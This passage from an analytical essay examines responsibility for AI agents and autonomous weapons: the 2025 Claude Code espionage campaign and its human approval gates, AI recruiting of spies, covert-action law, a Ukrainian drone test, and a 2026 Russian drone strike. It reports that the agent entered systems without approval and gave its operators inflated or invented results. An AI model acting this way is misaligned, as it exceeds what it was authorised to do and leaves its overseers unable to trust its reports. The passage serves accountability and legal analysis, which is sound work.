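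The commander is responsible for deciding to use the agent for a particular task, for the order it receives, and for how much time people have to check its proposals. A commander who knows that the agent cannot reliably tell a school from a barracks should not use it to choose which buildings to target.

Some of the responsibility lies above the engineer and the commander. If a new model arrives within 30 days and a board has waived part of its testing, neither of them may have had the chance to learn its weaknesses. The number of agents creates a similar problem. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Pentagon intelligence security official says that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Leaders who field more agents than their staff can monitor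 have accepted that some will go wrong unnoticed.

After a wrongful strike, an inquiry would need to know which version of the model was running, what the agent searched, what it discarded and what appeared on the screen. Before anyone uses the system, engineers have to build in a way to record this information. Without that record, investigators may establish little more than the name of the officer who approved the strike.

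## The 2025 espionage campaign run largely by Claude Code

AI agents did most of the work in a 2025 spying campaign, and the public record of it is fairly detailed. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the company could see much of what they asked for and what the agent did. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. People approved the main steps, typically after a few minutes of reading.

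### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The group had aimed at roughly 30 targets, among them large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. By its estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. At its peak the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second, which human hackers could not have matched. (Anthropic's announcement first spoke of thousands per second, an error it corrected the next day.)

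The agent also kept notes on each intrusion, so that one operator could pick up where another had stopped. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams. Those teams may have used the access without having approved anything the agent did to get it.

### What people decided

People made at least five kinds of decision:

- They chose the targets. Each campaign began when an operator entered the name of an organisation.
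- They built the framework that ran the agents and determined when they had to report back.
- They approved the move to exploitation, meaning the step from looking for weaknesses to breaking in.
- They authorised the use of stolen usernames and passwords to go further into a network.
- They decided what data to take and keep.

The first two are prior decisions about target selection and agent architecture, and the other three are authorisation gates. Anthropic estimates that there are perhaps four to six such decision points per hacking campaign.

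Two of the gates gave people less control than the list suggests. According to Anthropic's stage-by-stage account, people reviewed the stolen passwords but apparently were asked to authorise access only to particularly sensitive systems, so the agent entered the others without approval. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, a person approved what to take only after the agent had copied the records and sorted them by value. Refusing at that point could still have limited the theft.

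### The human share of the time

Anthropic gives timings for two examples. The human share follows from a simple formula:

human share = review time ÷ (review time + AI working time)

| Example | AI working time | Human review | Share if longer work got longer review | Lowest and highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 3 to 4% | 0.8 to 14% |
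| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 4 to 5% | 1.4 to 14% |

The most likely figures, 3 to 5 per cent, are well below the 10 to 20 per cent that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. The two ranges are compatible because people also spent time choosing targets and setting up campaigns, and Anthropic does not say that it measured effort in hours.

If each campaign had four to six decision points and each took 2 to 20 minutes, a person spent between eight minutes and two hours approving the intrusion into one organisation. Going through every decision point for all 30 targets would have taken at least 4 hours and at most 60, which is less than two working weeks for one person. The real total was probably lower because most of the attempts failed.

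### Whether a few minutes is a real decision

A review of two to ten minutes is 6 to 30 times as long as the Israeli officer B. said he spent on a name from Lavender's list. It is long enough to decide whether to break into a company one has already chosen to spy on. The operators made the morally important choice when they entered the target, and they wanted the break-in, so the short review does not excuse them. In Gaza and Minab, by contrast, a longer review might have shown that the target was the wrong one and given the person approving it a reason to stop.

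A few minutes is not long enough to check several hours of an agent's work. Claude's work needed checking because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to validate every claimed result carefully. Either they did this outside the few minutes of review, in which case the human share was higher than the table indicates, or they approved some steps based on false reports.

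The human operators caught at least some of Claude's errors. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *Wall Street Journal* that people stepped in at a few points to say things like "Yes, continue" or "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?", according to an unofficial copy of a Verge story. Asking an agent whether it is sure is a weak check, because the agent that made the mistake also gives the answer.

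A false claim of success mostly wastes a spy's time, though an invented secret could also mislead the government that receives it. The same fault in an agent that proposes targets for air strikes could kill people. A gate protects outsiders only if the person at it has some reason to protect them, and the gates in this campaign served only the attackers, who wanted to avoid detection and collect useful data.

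Responsibility for what the agent did between gates is harder to assign. Suppose it had used a stolen password to enter a server that a chemical company shared with a hospital, and had disrupted the hospital's records. Nobody would have chosen the hospital or approved the step. By Himmelreich's test, the operators would still be responsible for the disruption, because they chose to let the agent find its own way through networks whose connections they did not know.

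### Doubts about the 90 per cent

Several outside experts thought Anthropic had overstated the AI's independence. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why models that refuse or mislead everyone else would comply so readily with attackers. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had invented nothing new. The article also notes the low success rate and raises the possibility that hackers using conventional methods would have broken into more of the 30 organisations.

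Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* were similarly cautious. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen considered the campaign a hybrid operation directed by humans. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but found it frightening that the AI had largely coordinated them by itself.

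Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. If an operator tested passwords by hand, its figures would omit that work and overstate the AI's share. The estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is therefore uncertain, and nobody outside the company has the data to check it.

Later evidence weakens the broader doubt that AI could carry out so long a chain of steps. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 steps of a simulated network intrusion in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, although it struggled against a well-defended network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*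 (2026) reports that people often oversaw these operations rather than carrying them out hands-on.

The exact share of the work the agent did makes little difference to the operators' responsibility, because they picked the organisations and wanted the data either way. The share matters more for how many such campaigns a small team can run.

### When a state answers for a cyber operation

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but this does not establish that China is legally responsible for the campaign. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a study by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution traces an operation to its origin and methods. Political attribution is a public accusation, which may rest on intelligence alone. Legal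 attribution treats the conduct as the state's own. A victim state needs legal attribution before it may lawfully take countermeasures.

Legal attribution follows the general rules on state responsibility, which also apply to unlawful attacks in war. Under these rules, the answer depends on who was giving Claude its orders:

- If they were military or intelligence officers acting in their official role, the state answers for them, even if they exceeded their orders.
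- If they worked for a company that national law had given governmental powers, such as a contractor for national cyber defence, the state also answers for what they did in that role.
- If they were private hackers, the state answers only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Whatever they did beyond its instructions does not count as the state's act.
- If the state merely funded, equipped, sheltered or tolerated them, it does not answer for the operation, unless it later clearly adopts the conduct as its own.

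The prevailing test for control over private groups, from the International Court of Justice, requires the state to have "effective control" of the particular operation from start to finish, including the power to make it fail. Some lawyers prefer a looser test of "overall control", which requires only that the state support an organised group and help plan its activities. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that the looser test has become the rule for cyber operations, and note that a loose collective of hackers may not be organised enough to meet it.

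Authorisation gates could help prove effective control. If a government official approved each escalation, the log would record that someone with the power to stop the operation chose to continue it. A government that wanted to avoid responsibility would therefore have a reason to give a private group money and a capable agent, then leave them alone. Chen and colleagues warn that systems working with little human involvement obscure the human agency that state responsibility traditionally requires.

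None of these rules mentions an agent that goes further than its operators intended. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues, in the context of the ban on the use of force, that foreseeability and causation can keep states accountable. The first question is whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and the second is whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. In the case of the imaginary hospital, nothing would have happened to its records without the campaign, so the answer to the first question is clearly no. The answer to the second depends on whether a careful operator would have expected to find other organisations on the network, and most would.

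To be responsible, a state must also have broken a rule, and spying in itself may not break one. According to interface's *Cyber red flags*, the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding study of international law in cyberspace, agreed that customary law does not prohibit espionage in itself, though a particular aspect of an operation can be unlawful. CCDCOE's *Scenario 02* explains that a state that has broken a rule must stop and make full reparation.

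A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said he was not familiar with Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 but objected to accusations made without evidence, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The Star notes that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers or named the organisations they targeted. Sharma, in *The First AI-Powered Cyberattack*, adds that no government or independent researcher had publicly confirmed the attribution. The injured state usually investigates and presents the evidence, but in this case a private company holds much of it.

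Attribution has become even harder in later cases. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, but also a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran what CyberScoop calls an exploit foundry. According to CyberScoop's summary, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. A large, competent operation is therefore weaker evidence of a government's involvement than it used to be.

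### What the model's developer answers for

Although Anthropic did not choose the targets and had trained Claude to avoid such work, it is responsible for its own part, including who gets access to the model, how well the safeguards hold, how quickly it notices misuse and whom it warns. Misuse of this kind was foreseeable. Earlier in 2025 the company had reported intrusions in which people directed the operation themselves and used its model to help, and it says it had predicted that these abilities would grow.

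The safeguards failed for long enough that the group broke into several organisations. Whether that amounts to negligence depends on how good the precautions were and how soon they worked. Anthropic's report gives the month of detection but no start date for the campaign, so readers cannot tell whether the agent had been operating for days or months. An engineer judging a bridge by Simpson and Müller's tolerance level would want that kind of figure before deciding whether anyone was at fault.

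In its GTG-1002 report, Anthropic asks why a company should keep releasing models that people can misuse on this scale. It answers that the same abilities are crucial for defence, and that its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. This is a reasonable argument about overall risk, but it needs evidence that defenders gain more than attackers, and the report does not try to measure either side's gain.

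After the campaign, Anthropic expanded its detection systems and began work on spotting autonomous attacks earlier. WDBO reports that in September 2026 the company said it had "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". Disclosure helps other companies defend themselves, and it gave outside experts something to criticise. But it falls short of accountability as long as the company decides what to publish and no outside body can examine the logs and impose consequences.

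Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude from the case that defenders cannot rely on a model to prevent its own misuse. They want European governments to monitor agents while they run, because existing EU rules are written for human operators and software whose behaviour does not change. The developer can also act before misuse occurs. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release, citing the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, and gave it first to organisations that maintain critical software. In June it extended access to 150 more organisations. These release conditions are like a commander's limits on where a weapon may fly, except that the supplier sets them.

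### AI systems that recruit spies

A government that uses AI agents for its own spying can decide in advance who will be responsible for what they do. In 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposed that US intelligence agencies build AI "case officers". A case officer recruits and manages foreign sources. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* describes software that would search for people with access to secrets, work out what might motivate them and talk to hundreds of them at once under false identities.

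The paper opens with a story, written by a language model, about an officer in 2028. Her AI system identifies a frustrated researcher in a foreign ministry and, with her permission, starts a conversation on a technical message board. After about a week the researcher offers a secure way to communicate, and the officer takes over.

SCSP reserves four kinds of decision for people: the final choice of a person to target, the formal decision to recruit, the assignment of high-risk tasks, and any step that carries significant legal, diplomatic or moral risk. Each operation would have a named "Responsible Officer", such as the head of the local CIA station, who would answer to Congress or an internal review if the operation went wrong. The system would log every message and the reason for it, and agencies would report regularly to their overseers.

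These rules address SCSP's warning that if a source recruited by the AI is caught and executed, the programmer, the supervising officer and the agency's director could each blame one of the others. Naming an officer beforehand means that somebody has to explain what happened, but it is fair to that officer only if he or she had a realistic chance of preventing it. SCSP expects one case officer to oversee dozens of recruitment efforts. An officer overseeing 60 would have eight minutes for each in an eight-hour day, about as long as GTG-1002's operators spent on a gate. A station chief who had read none of the conversations could easily end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

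An officer's approval at the recruitment stage may also come too late. By the time the officer formally decides to recruit, the target may have confided in a machine for months, and in some countries those messages would be enough to send someone to prison. Choosing whom to approach therefore needs at least as much care as deciding whom to recruit. Logs would help an inquiry, but SCSP suggests that the AI write its own reasons into them. Claude's reports to its operators show the risk of trusting an agent's account of its work.

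*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), written by a former CIA case officer for the agency's journal, proposes more modest uses of AI. It mainly recommends AI as an adviser that helps officers prepare for meetings, but it also suggests an "AI officer" for first contact with walk-ins, people who turn up and offer information. Many walk-ins are frauds or work for the other side, so this would spare human officers some danger. But Mulligan notes that some of the best sources began as walk-ins, so the agency would be responsible for any genuine ones its software turned away.

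### The written finding before a covert action

American law already requires a named person, the president, to take responsibility in advance for covert actions, which aim to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to first determine that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. This determination, called a finding, must be written and name every agency that takes a significant part. In an emergency the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.

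A finding cannot approve something that has already happened. This rule goes back to the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sent missiles to Iran. After the affair became public, Reagan issued a directive in 1987 that required written findings and banned retroactive ones (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The later statute was a firmer safeguard because a president could revoke the directive without asking Congress.

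The president must normally report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees before the action begins, though in extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only a few congressional leaders. Agencies may not spend money on the action until the president has made the finding.

However, the law exempts activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. An American operation like GTG-1002's, which only stole data, would need no finding, and neither would an AI case officer that only recruited sources. Agencies may still have a weaker duty to report such operations to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* lists new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones among the activities that agencies must report. Software that befriends hundreds of foreigners at once would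 seem to qualify.

Traditional military activities are exempt too. In a companion paper, the Congressional Research Service explains that the Pentagon generally tells Congress about secret military operations after they have started. The Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents, which would disable targets inside an adversary's networks, might be exempt on these grounds, although they could do far more damage than a spy who copies files.

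Where the law does require a finding, the president must also notify Congress of any significant change to the approved action, such as one that brings a significant risk of loss of life or needs wider authority. Human officers can recognise that they are about to make such a change and ask their superiors. An agent that sets its own sub-goals might make one within minutes, so its designers would have to build the legal test into an authorisation check that stops the agent beforehand.

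A finding makes it hard for a president to deny having approved an operation, at least before Congress. It offers much less to the people the operation harms, because the committees usually work in secret. A foreign company whose systems were wrecked by an American AI agent might never learn that the president had signed a finding.

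## The 2024 Ukrainian drone test: attacking whatever is in an area

The spies who used Claude Code could read the agent's reports and stop it. In a Ukrainian drone test in 2024, nobody could get reports from the drones or stop them after launch, according to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, instructed to attack everything they found in a set area.

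### What Kokhanovskyy described

The drones were programmed to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, dev.ua reports. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an onboard AI model searched for targets by itself. They had no video or other link to an operator. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), piloted drones later inspected the area, and the result was put at "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

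This account comes entirely from one participant. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the subject, since he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, as Small Wars Journal reported in June. Even if he is right about the launch, nobody saw the attacks, and finding bodies with piloted drones on a busy front does not establish what killed them. If each drone hit a different target, two soldiers and a truck would account for only three of the ten drones, leaving the other seven unexplained.

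Headlines called these the first killings by fully autonomous drones, but a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones with a "fire, forget and find" capability had attacked retreating forces in Libya in 2020. Neither case is documented well enough to establish which came first.

Ukraine's stated policy is not to field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Its rules forbid drones from targeting people fully autonomously in the final stage of an attack. According to Tom's Hardware, officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. If the ban already applied at the time of the 2024 test, someone either broke it or granted an exception.

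Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the test. One academic concluded from this that the test must have shown that drones are more effective with people in the loop, but the ban would explain the lack of a second test equally well.

### Area, time and target profile

The drones had no operator after launch, so the release conditions (an area, a time and a target profile) were the only control anyone had over whom they killed.

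The target profile seems to have excluded almost nothing. The drones presumably did not attack trees, so the model must have recognised some kinds of object, perhaps people and vehicles. But that profile would not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. If the drones really attacked everything they saw, the people who planned the test relied on the choice of area to limit what the drones attacked, which is normally the purpose of a target profile.

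An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position. Suppose a timer switches the drone to attack mode after ten minutes, and a headwind slows it by 6 kilometres an hour. It will start searching a kilometre short of the area, possibly over its own side's trenches or a village. Satellite navigation would correct the error, but jamming near the front often disables it. Anyone who relies on an area limit therefore has to know how the drone determines its position and what it does when it can't.

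An area that is empty at launch may be occupied by the time the search begins, and the longer the drones search, the more people can walk or drive into it. A time limit reduces this risk, but only if the weapon has a reliable way to end its search, such as landing or disarming itself.

### The rules that apply to an attack

The first rule is distinction, which allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at that time. A truck carrying ammunition qualifies, but the ICRC warns that a weapon meant to attack it could easily attack the same model of truck carrying a family away from the fighting, which is not a military objective. Civilians are protected unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers become protected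 once they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.

Being in a combat zone does not make someone a lawful target. Lawyers for Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, tried to justify attacks by pointing to the character of the zones they hit. The appeals judges rejected this argument in 2009 and held that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets case by case.

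Indiscriminate attacks breach the same principle. The ICRC's *Rule 12* defines them as attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, or that use a weapon which cannot be so directed or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The law also forbids treating several separate military objectives in a populated area as a single one. The ICRC (2020) explains that these bans are absolute, so an army cannot justify such an attack by saying that a more careful one was impractical. According to the ICRC's later paper on autonomous weapons, an attack is indiscriminate if the user activates the weapon without knowing what besides enemy vehicles could trigger it.

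Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. It depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on how many people died. Destroying one truck brings only a small advantage, so the rule would permit little civilian harm. Either the drone would have to be able to recognize an occupied farmhouse beside the truck and not attack, or somebody would have to make sure beforehand that there were no occupied farmhouses in the area.

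The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Where several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The duty falls on those who plan or decide on an attack. Britain's military manual applies it to everyone from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. An officer who draws the boundary of a search area has that discretion.

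### Sari's account of verifying a target

These duties are hard to apply when nobody knows at launch what the target will be. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) asks what verification requires in such cases and divides it into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. He calls the last part individuation.

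His main example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area and listens for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, dives at a match, and breaks off if the radar goes silent. People decide before launch that such radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be. The Harpy then establishes that this particular emitter is one of them. Set beside it, the Ukrainian test looks like this:

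| Part of verification | Harpy | 2024 test, as Kokhanovskyy described it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff build the signal library; the weapon detects signals | Planners study the area; the drones search it |
| Judging reliability | The weapon applies a required level of certainty | Unknown |
| Legal classification | Staff decide that enemy air-defence radars may be attacked | Planners treat everything in the area as a target |
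| Individuation | The weapon confirms that the signal matches | The drones confirm little more than that something is there |

The Harpy is an easy case because it recognises its target by the feature that makes it a target. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition trained to recognise a type of target by its appearance. If such a weapon searched for several kinds of vehicle, it would use visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones. Its reliability would depend on how well a vehicle's appearance indicated military use.

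Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying a target when activating an autonomous weapon, because the duty concerns a specific person or object and there is none yet. The same goes for proportionality, since no one can weigh the harm to a target's surroundings without knowing where it will be. Those who launch the weapon remain bound by both rules and have three ways to comply:

- The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, who makes the assessment. This slows the attack.
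- The weapon can make the assessment itself. Sari notes near-universal agreement that current AI cannot make the value judgements that proportionality requires.
- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This demands less of the technology but rules out many attacks.

The planners of the Ukrainian test gave up the first option when they launched drones without a link. The other two require software that can recognise civilians and refrain from attacking, but these drones were meant to attack everything in the area. The test could therefore comply only if the planners had good reason to expect no civilians or civilian property there.

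### Where Sari and the Red Cross disagree

The ICRC wants commanders to assess every possible strike before launch because it holds that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful. Sari replies that this is impossible, because an operator cannot classify an object the weapon has not yet found. He adds that the ICRC's position, taken to its conclusion, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC itself does not believe. He finds nothing in the treaty that reserves the steps of verification for people, and thinks the test is whether a machine performs them well enough.

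Sari is right that approving a category is not the same as checking an object, but the ICRC can answer that a person may judge a whole class of strikes in advance if the class is narrow enough. An officer who sends a Harpy into a strip of sea where only warships carry the radars it targets has not checked any individual ship, yet has a sound basis for expecting every strike to be lawful. The two approaches restrict weapons like this in much the same way, but they differ on weapons that must classify what their sensors detect. The ICRC would not let a drone classify a truck as military, while Sari would allow it if tests showed that the drone was good enough.

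Even on Sari's more permissive view, if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to do so, other things being equal. After the test attack, piloted drones reached the area to look for the dead. Perhaps jamming had eased by then, or an earlier flight would have alerted the Russians. Otherwise, it is hard to see why a pilot could not have looked first.

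### The chance that a civilian is in the area

How much a smaller area helps can be worked out with a simple model. Suppose civilians are spread at random with an average density of *d* per square kilometre. Divide an area of *A* square kilometres into *n* tiny plots, each with a chance of about *dA/n* of containing someone. The chance that all of them are empty is (1 − *dA/n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−*dA*) as the plots get smaller. So:

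chance of at least one civilian = 1 − e^(−density × area)

The densities below are invented. The first might describe farmland that nearly everyone has left, and the second a village where a few people have stayed.

| Search area | One civilian per 5 km² | Two civilians per km² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 86% | almost 100% |
| 4 km² | 55% | almost 100% |
| 1 km² | 18% | 86% |
| 0.25 km² | 5% | 39% |
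| 0.05 km² | 1% | 10% |

The planners would have to confine the search to a square about 220 metres on each side to reduce the chance of a civilian being inside it to 1 per cent on the emptier land. In the village, the chance for a square that size would still be one in ten. Halving a small area roughly halves the risk, but halving a large one may barely reduce it, because a civilian is almost certain to be present either way. Repeated launches also increase the risk. If twenty launches each cover a different quarter of a square kilometre at the lower density, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one area contains a civilian.

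The formula can also account for time. If *c* civilians enter the area per hour and the search lasts *t* hours, the exponent becomes −(*dA* + *ct*). If one civilian enters a quarter-kilometre area every ten hours, then at the lower density a half-hour search raises the chance from 5 to 10 per cent, and a two-hour search raises it to 22 per cent.

People can also enter the area during the ten-minute flight before the search. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 800 metres in that time. To be sure that nobody could walk into a square 500 metres on each side, the planners would have to watch about 4 square kilometres, 16 times the area they want to attack. They would have to watch a much larger area to account for cars.

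The model's main weakness is its assumption that civilians are spread at random. In a war they gather in cellars, at wells and along the roads out. If the civilians in the first column lived in families of four, the chance of finding anyone in one square kilometre would fall from 18 to 5 per cent, but any drones that found someone would find four people. Soldiers also shelter in houses, so the places worth attacking may be where the remaining civilians are. The density is a guess, and planners who assume that everyone obeyed an evacuation order will guess too low, much as the Israeli estimates of how many people were left in a house could be too low. The formula also gives only the chance that a civilian is present, not the chance that a drone will attack, and it leaves out soldiers who are trying to surrender.

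### When such a launch could be lawful

An attack on an area is easiest to justify if the area is small and contains only enemy positions, and if people have watched it until shortly before launch. Armies have long fired artillery at trenches without seeing each soldier in them, and a soldier who is fighting is a lawful target even if he never sees the weapon coming. If the planners near Chasiv Yar had watched a stretch of trench all day and seen only Russian troops, they could argue they had directed the attack at a specific military objective.

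To make that argument, they would have to know beforehand who was in the area and how recent that information was, what the drones would recognise as a target and how often they erred, how accurately the drones would keep to the area, and when they would stop. How certain they had to be is disputed. Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Merely hoping that the area is empty would not meet any of these standards. When a UN tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence that enemy forces were there, found none and rejected that defence.

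As with Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, such limits would not protect anyone in the trench who was wounded or gave up during the attack. Artillery cannot spare these people either, but drones that search for individuals make the problem worse. When ten drones search one area, one may find a man whom another has already wounded, and anyone who launches ten together can foresee this. The law also forbids fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. The ICRC thinks that weapons which cannot recognise the wounded or the surrendering may violate this ban, especially in swarms. If Kokhanovskyy described the order accurately, it was to kill everything in an area, which comes very close to ordering that no one survive.

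Surrender is also hard for better software to recognise. There is no agreed signal for it. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle and one about to raise it may look similar in sensor data.

### What a person on the scene can notice

The best argument for keeping a person involved in such moments comes from Ramos (2026), a soldier who made the wrong decision in one. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, he recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

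Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by comparing the reports and pointing out contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could mistake for a target. He objects to using them in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Soldiers look at what the person does next, what is normal for the street and how others nearby behave. Ramos thinks software matches patterns and cannot make such judgements, however much data it has.

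His own story shows that being there is not enough, because he gave the wrong order despite having experienced men, good communications and several sources that agreed. His claim that more data and computing power cannot close the gap is a prediction, and software that recognises surrender or distress better than a tired soldier is conceivable. The story does support the view that somebody must be able to notice when the facts have changed and call off the attack. A pilot watching a video feed can sometimes do that from kilometres away, but nobody could do it with the drones in the Ukrainian test.

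The lack of a link also affects what happens after an attack. Ramos heard the panicked radio call and immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon that works without a data link may leave no video or operator's log for investigators. The planners could still have kept their map of the area, the intelligence they relied on and the drones' settings. These records would show who chose the area and what that person knew about the people in it. An inquiry would need this information before it could consider anyone's criminal liability.

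## The Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026: who can be held liable

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a large city near the front in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed a student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe that the drone had no link to an operator and used AI to look for its target. They recovered computers from drones of the same kind, so they know more about this strike than anyone outside Aero Center knows about the test near Chasiv Yar. Nobody has publicly identified the people who launched the drone, so we can only discuss what each person involved would be liable for.

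### What happened at the petrol station

The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Шподарева (2026), in *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* ("Strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia"), at first reported one dead and ten injured that afternoon. By evening, РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* ("Russia hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, there are dead and wounded") reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. Both counts total eleven people, so one of the wounded had presumably died by then, and another died later.

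The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Wreckage of such drones contained a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antenna for communicating with an operator. The computer's unencrypted data included images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognise and attack.

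A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable would also be radio-silent and have no antenna, so the code is the best evidence of autonomy. All of the evidence comes from one of the warring parties. The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. That drone was probably autonomous, but a court would want more evidence.

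Meduza and The Insider both report that people sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was meant to choose its final target by itself, and that it had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The international lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes instead, in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, that the operators programmed it to destroy the tanks. In both versions a person had decided that propane tanks were something to attack, but the versions differ on whether that person launched the drone or trained its software.

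The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that civilians were sheltering nearby. The deaths therefore resulted from a navigation failure, not from the AI's choice of target, and a cruise missile without AI could have failed in the same way.

No public evidence connects the strike to a case that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which Russian developers had used Claude to write software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones. The two are easy to confuse, and the headline of Fišić (2026), in *Rusi uz pomoć AI modela kojeg koriste milijuni razvili ubojita oružja* ("Russians develop deadly weapons with an AI model used by millions"), even mentions petrol stations, though in Kyiv. Anthropic does not mention Zaporizhzhia in its account of the group. It describes probable freelancers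 who started the project in mid-May 2026 and tested their code in simulations and on development boards. Ukraine says Russia was already testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia that month.

### The launcher and the planner: intent and knowledge

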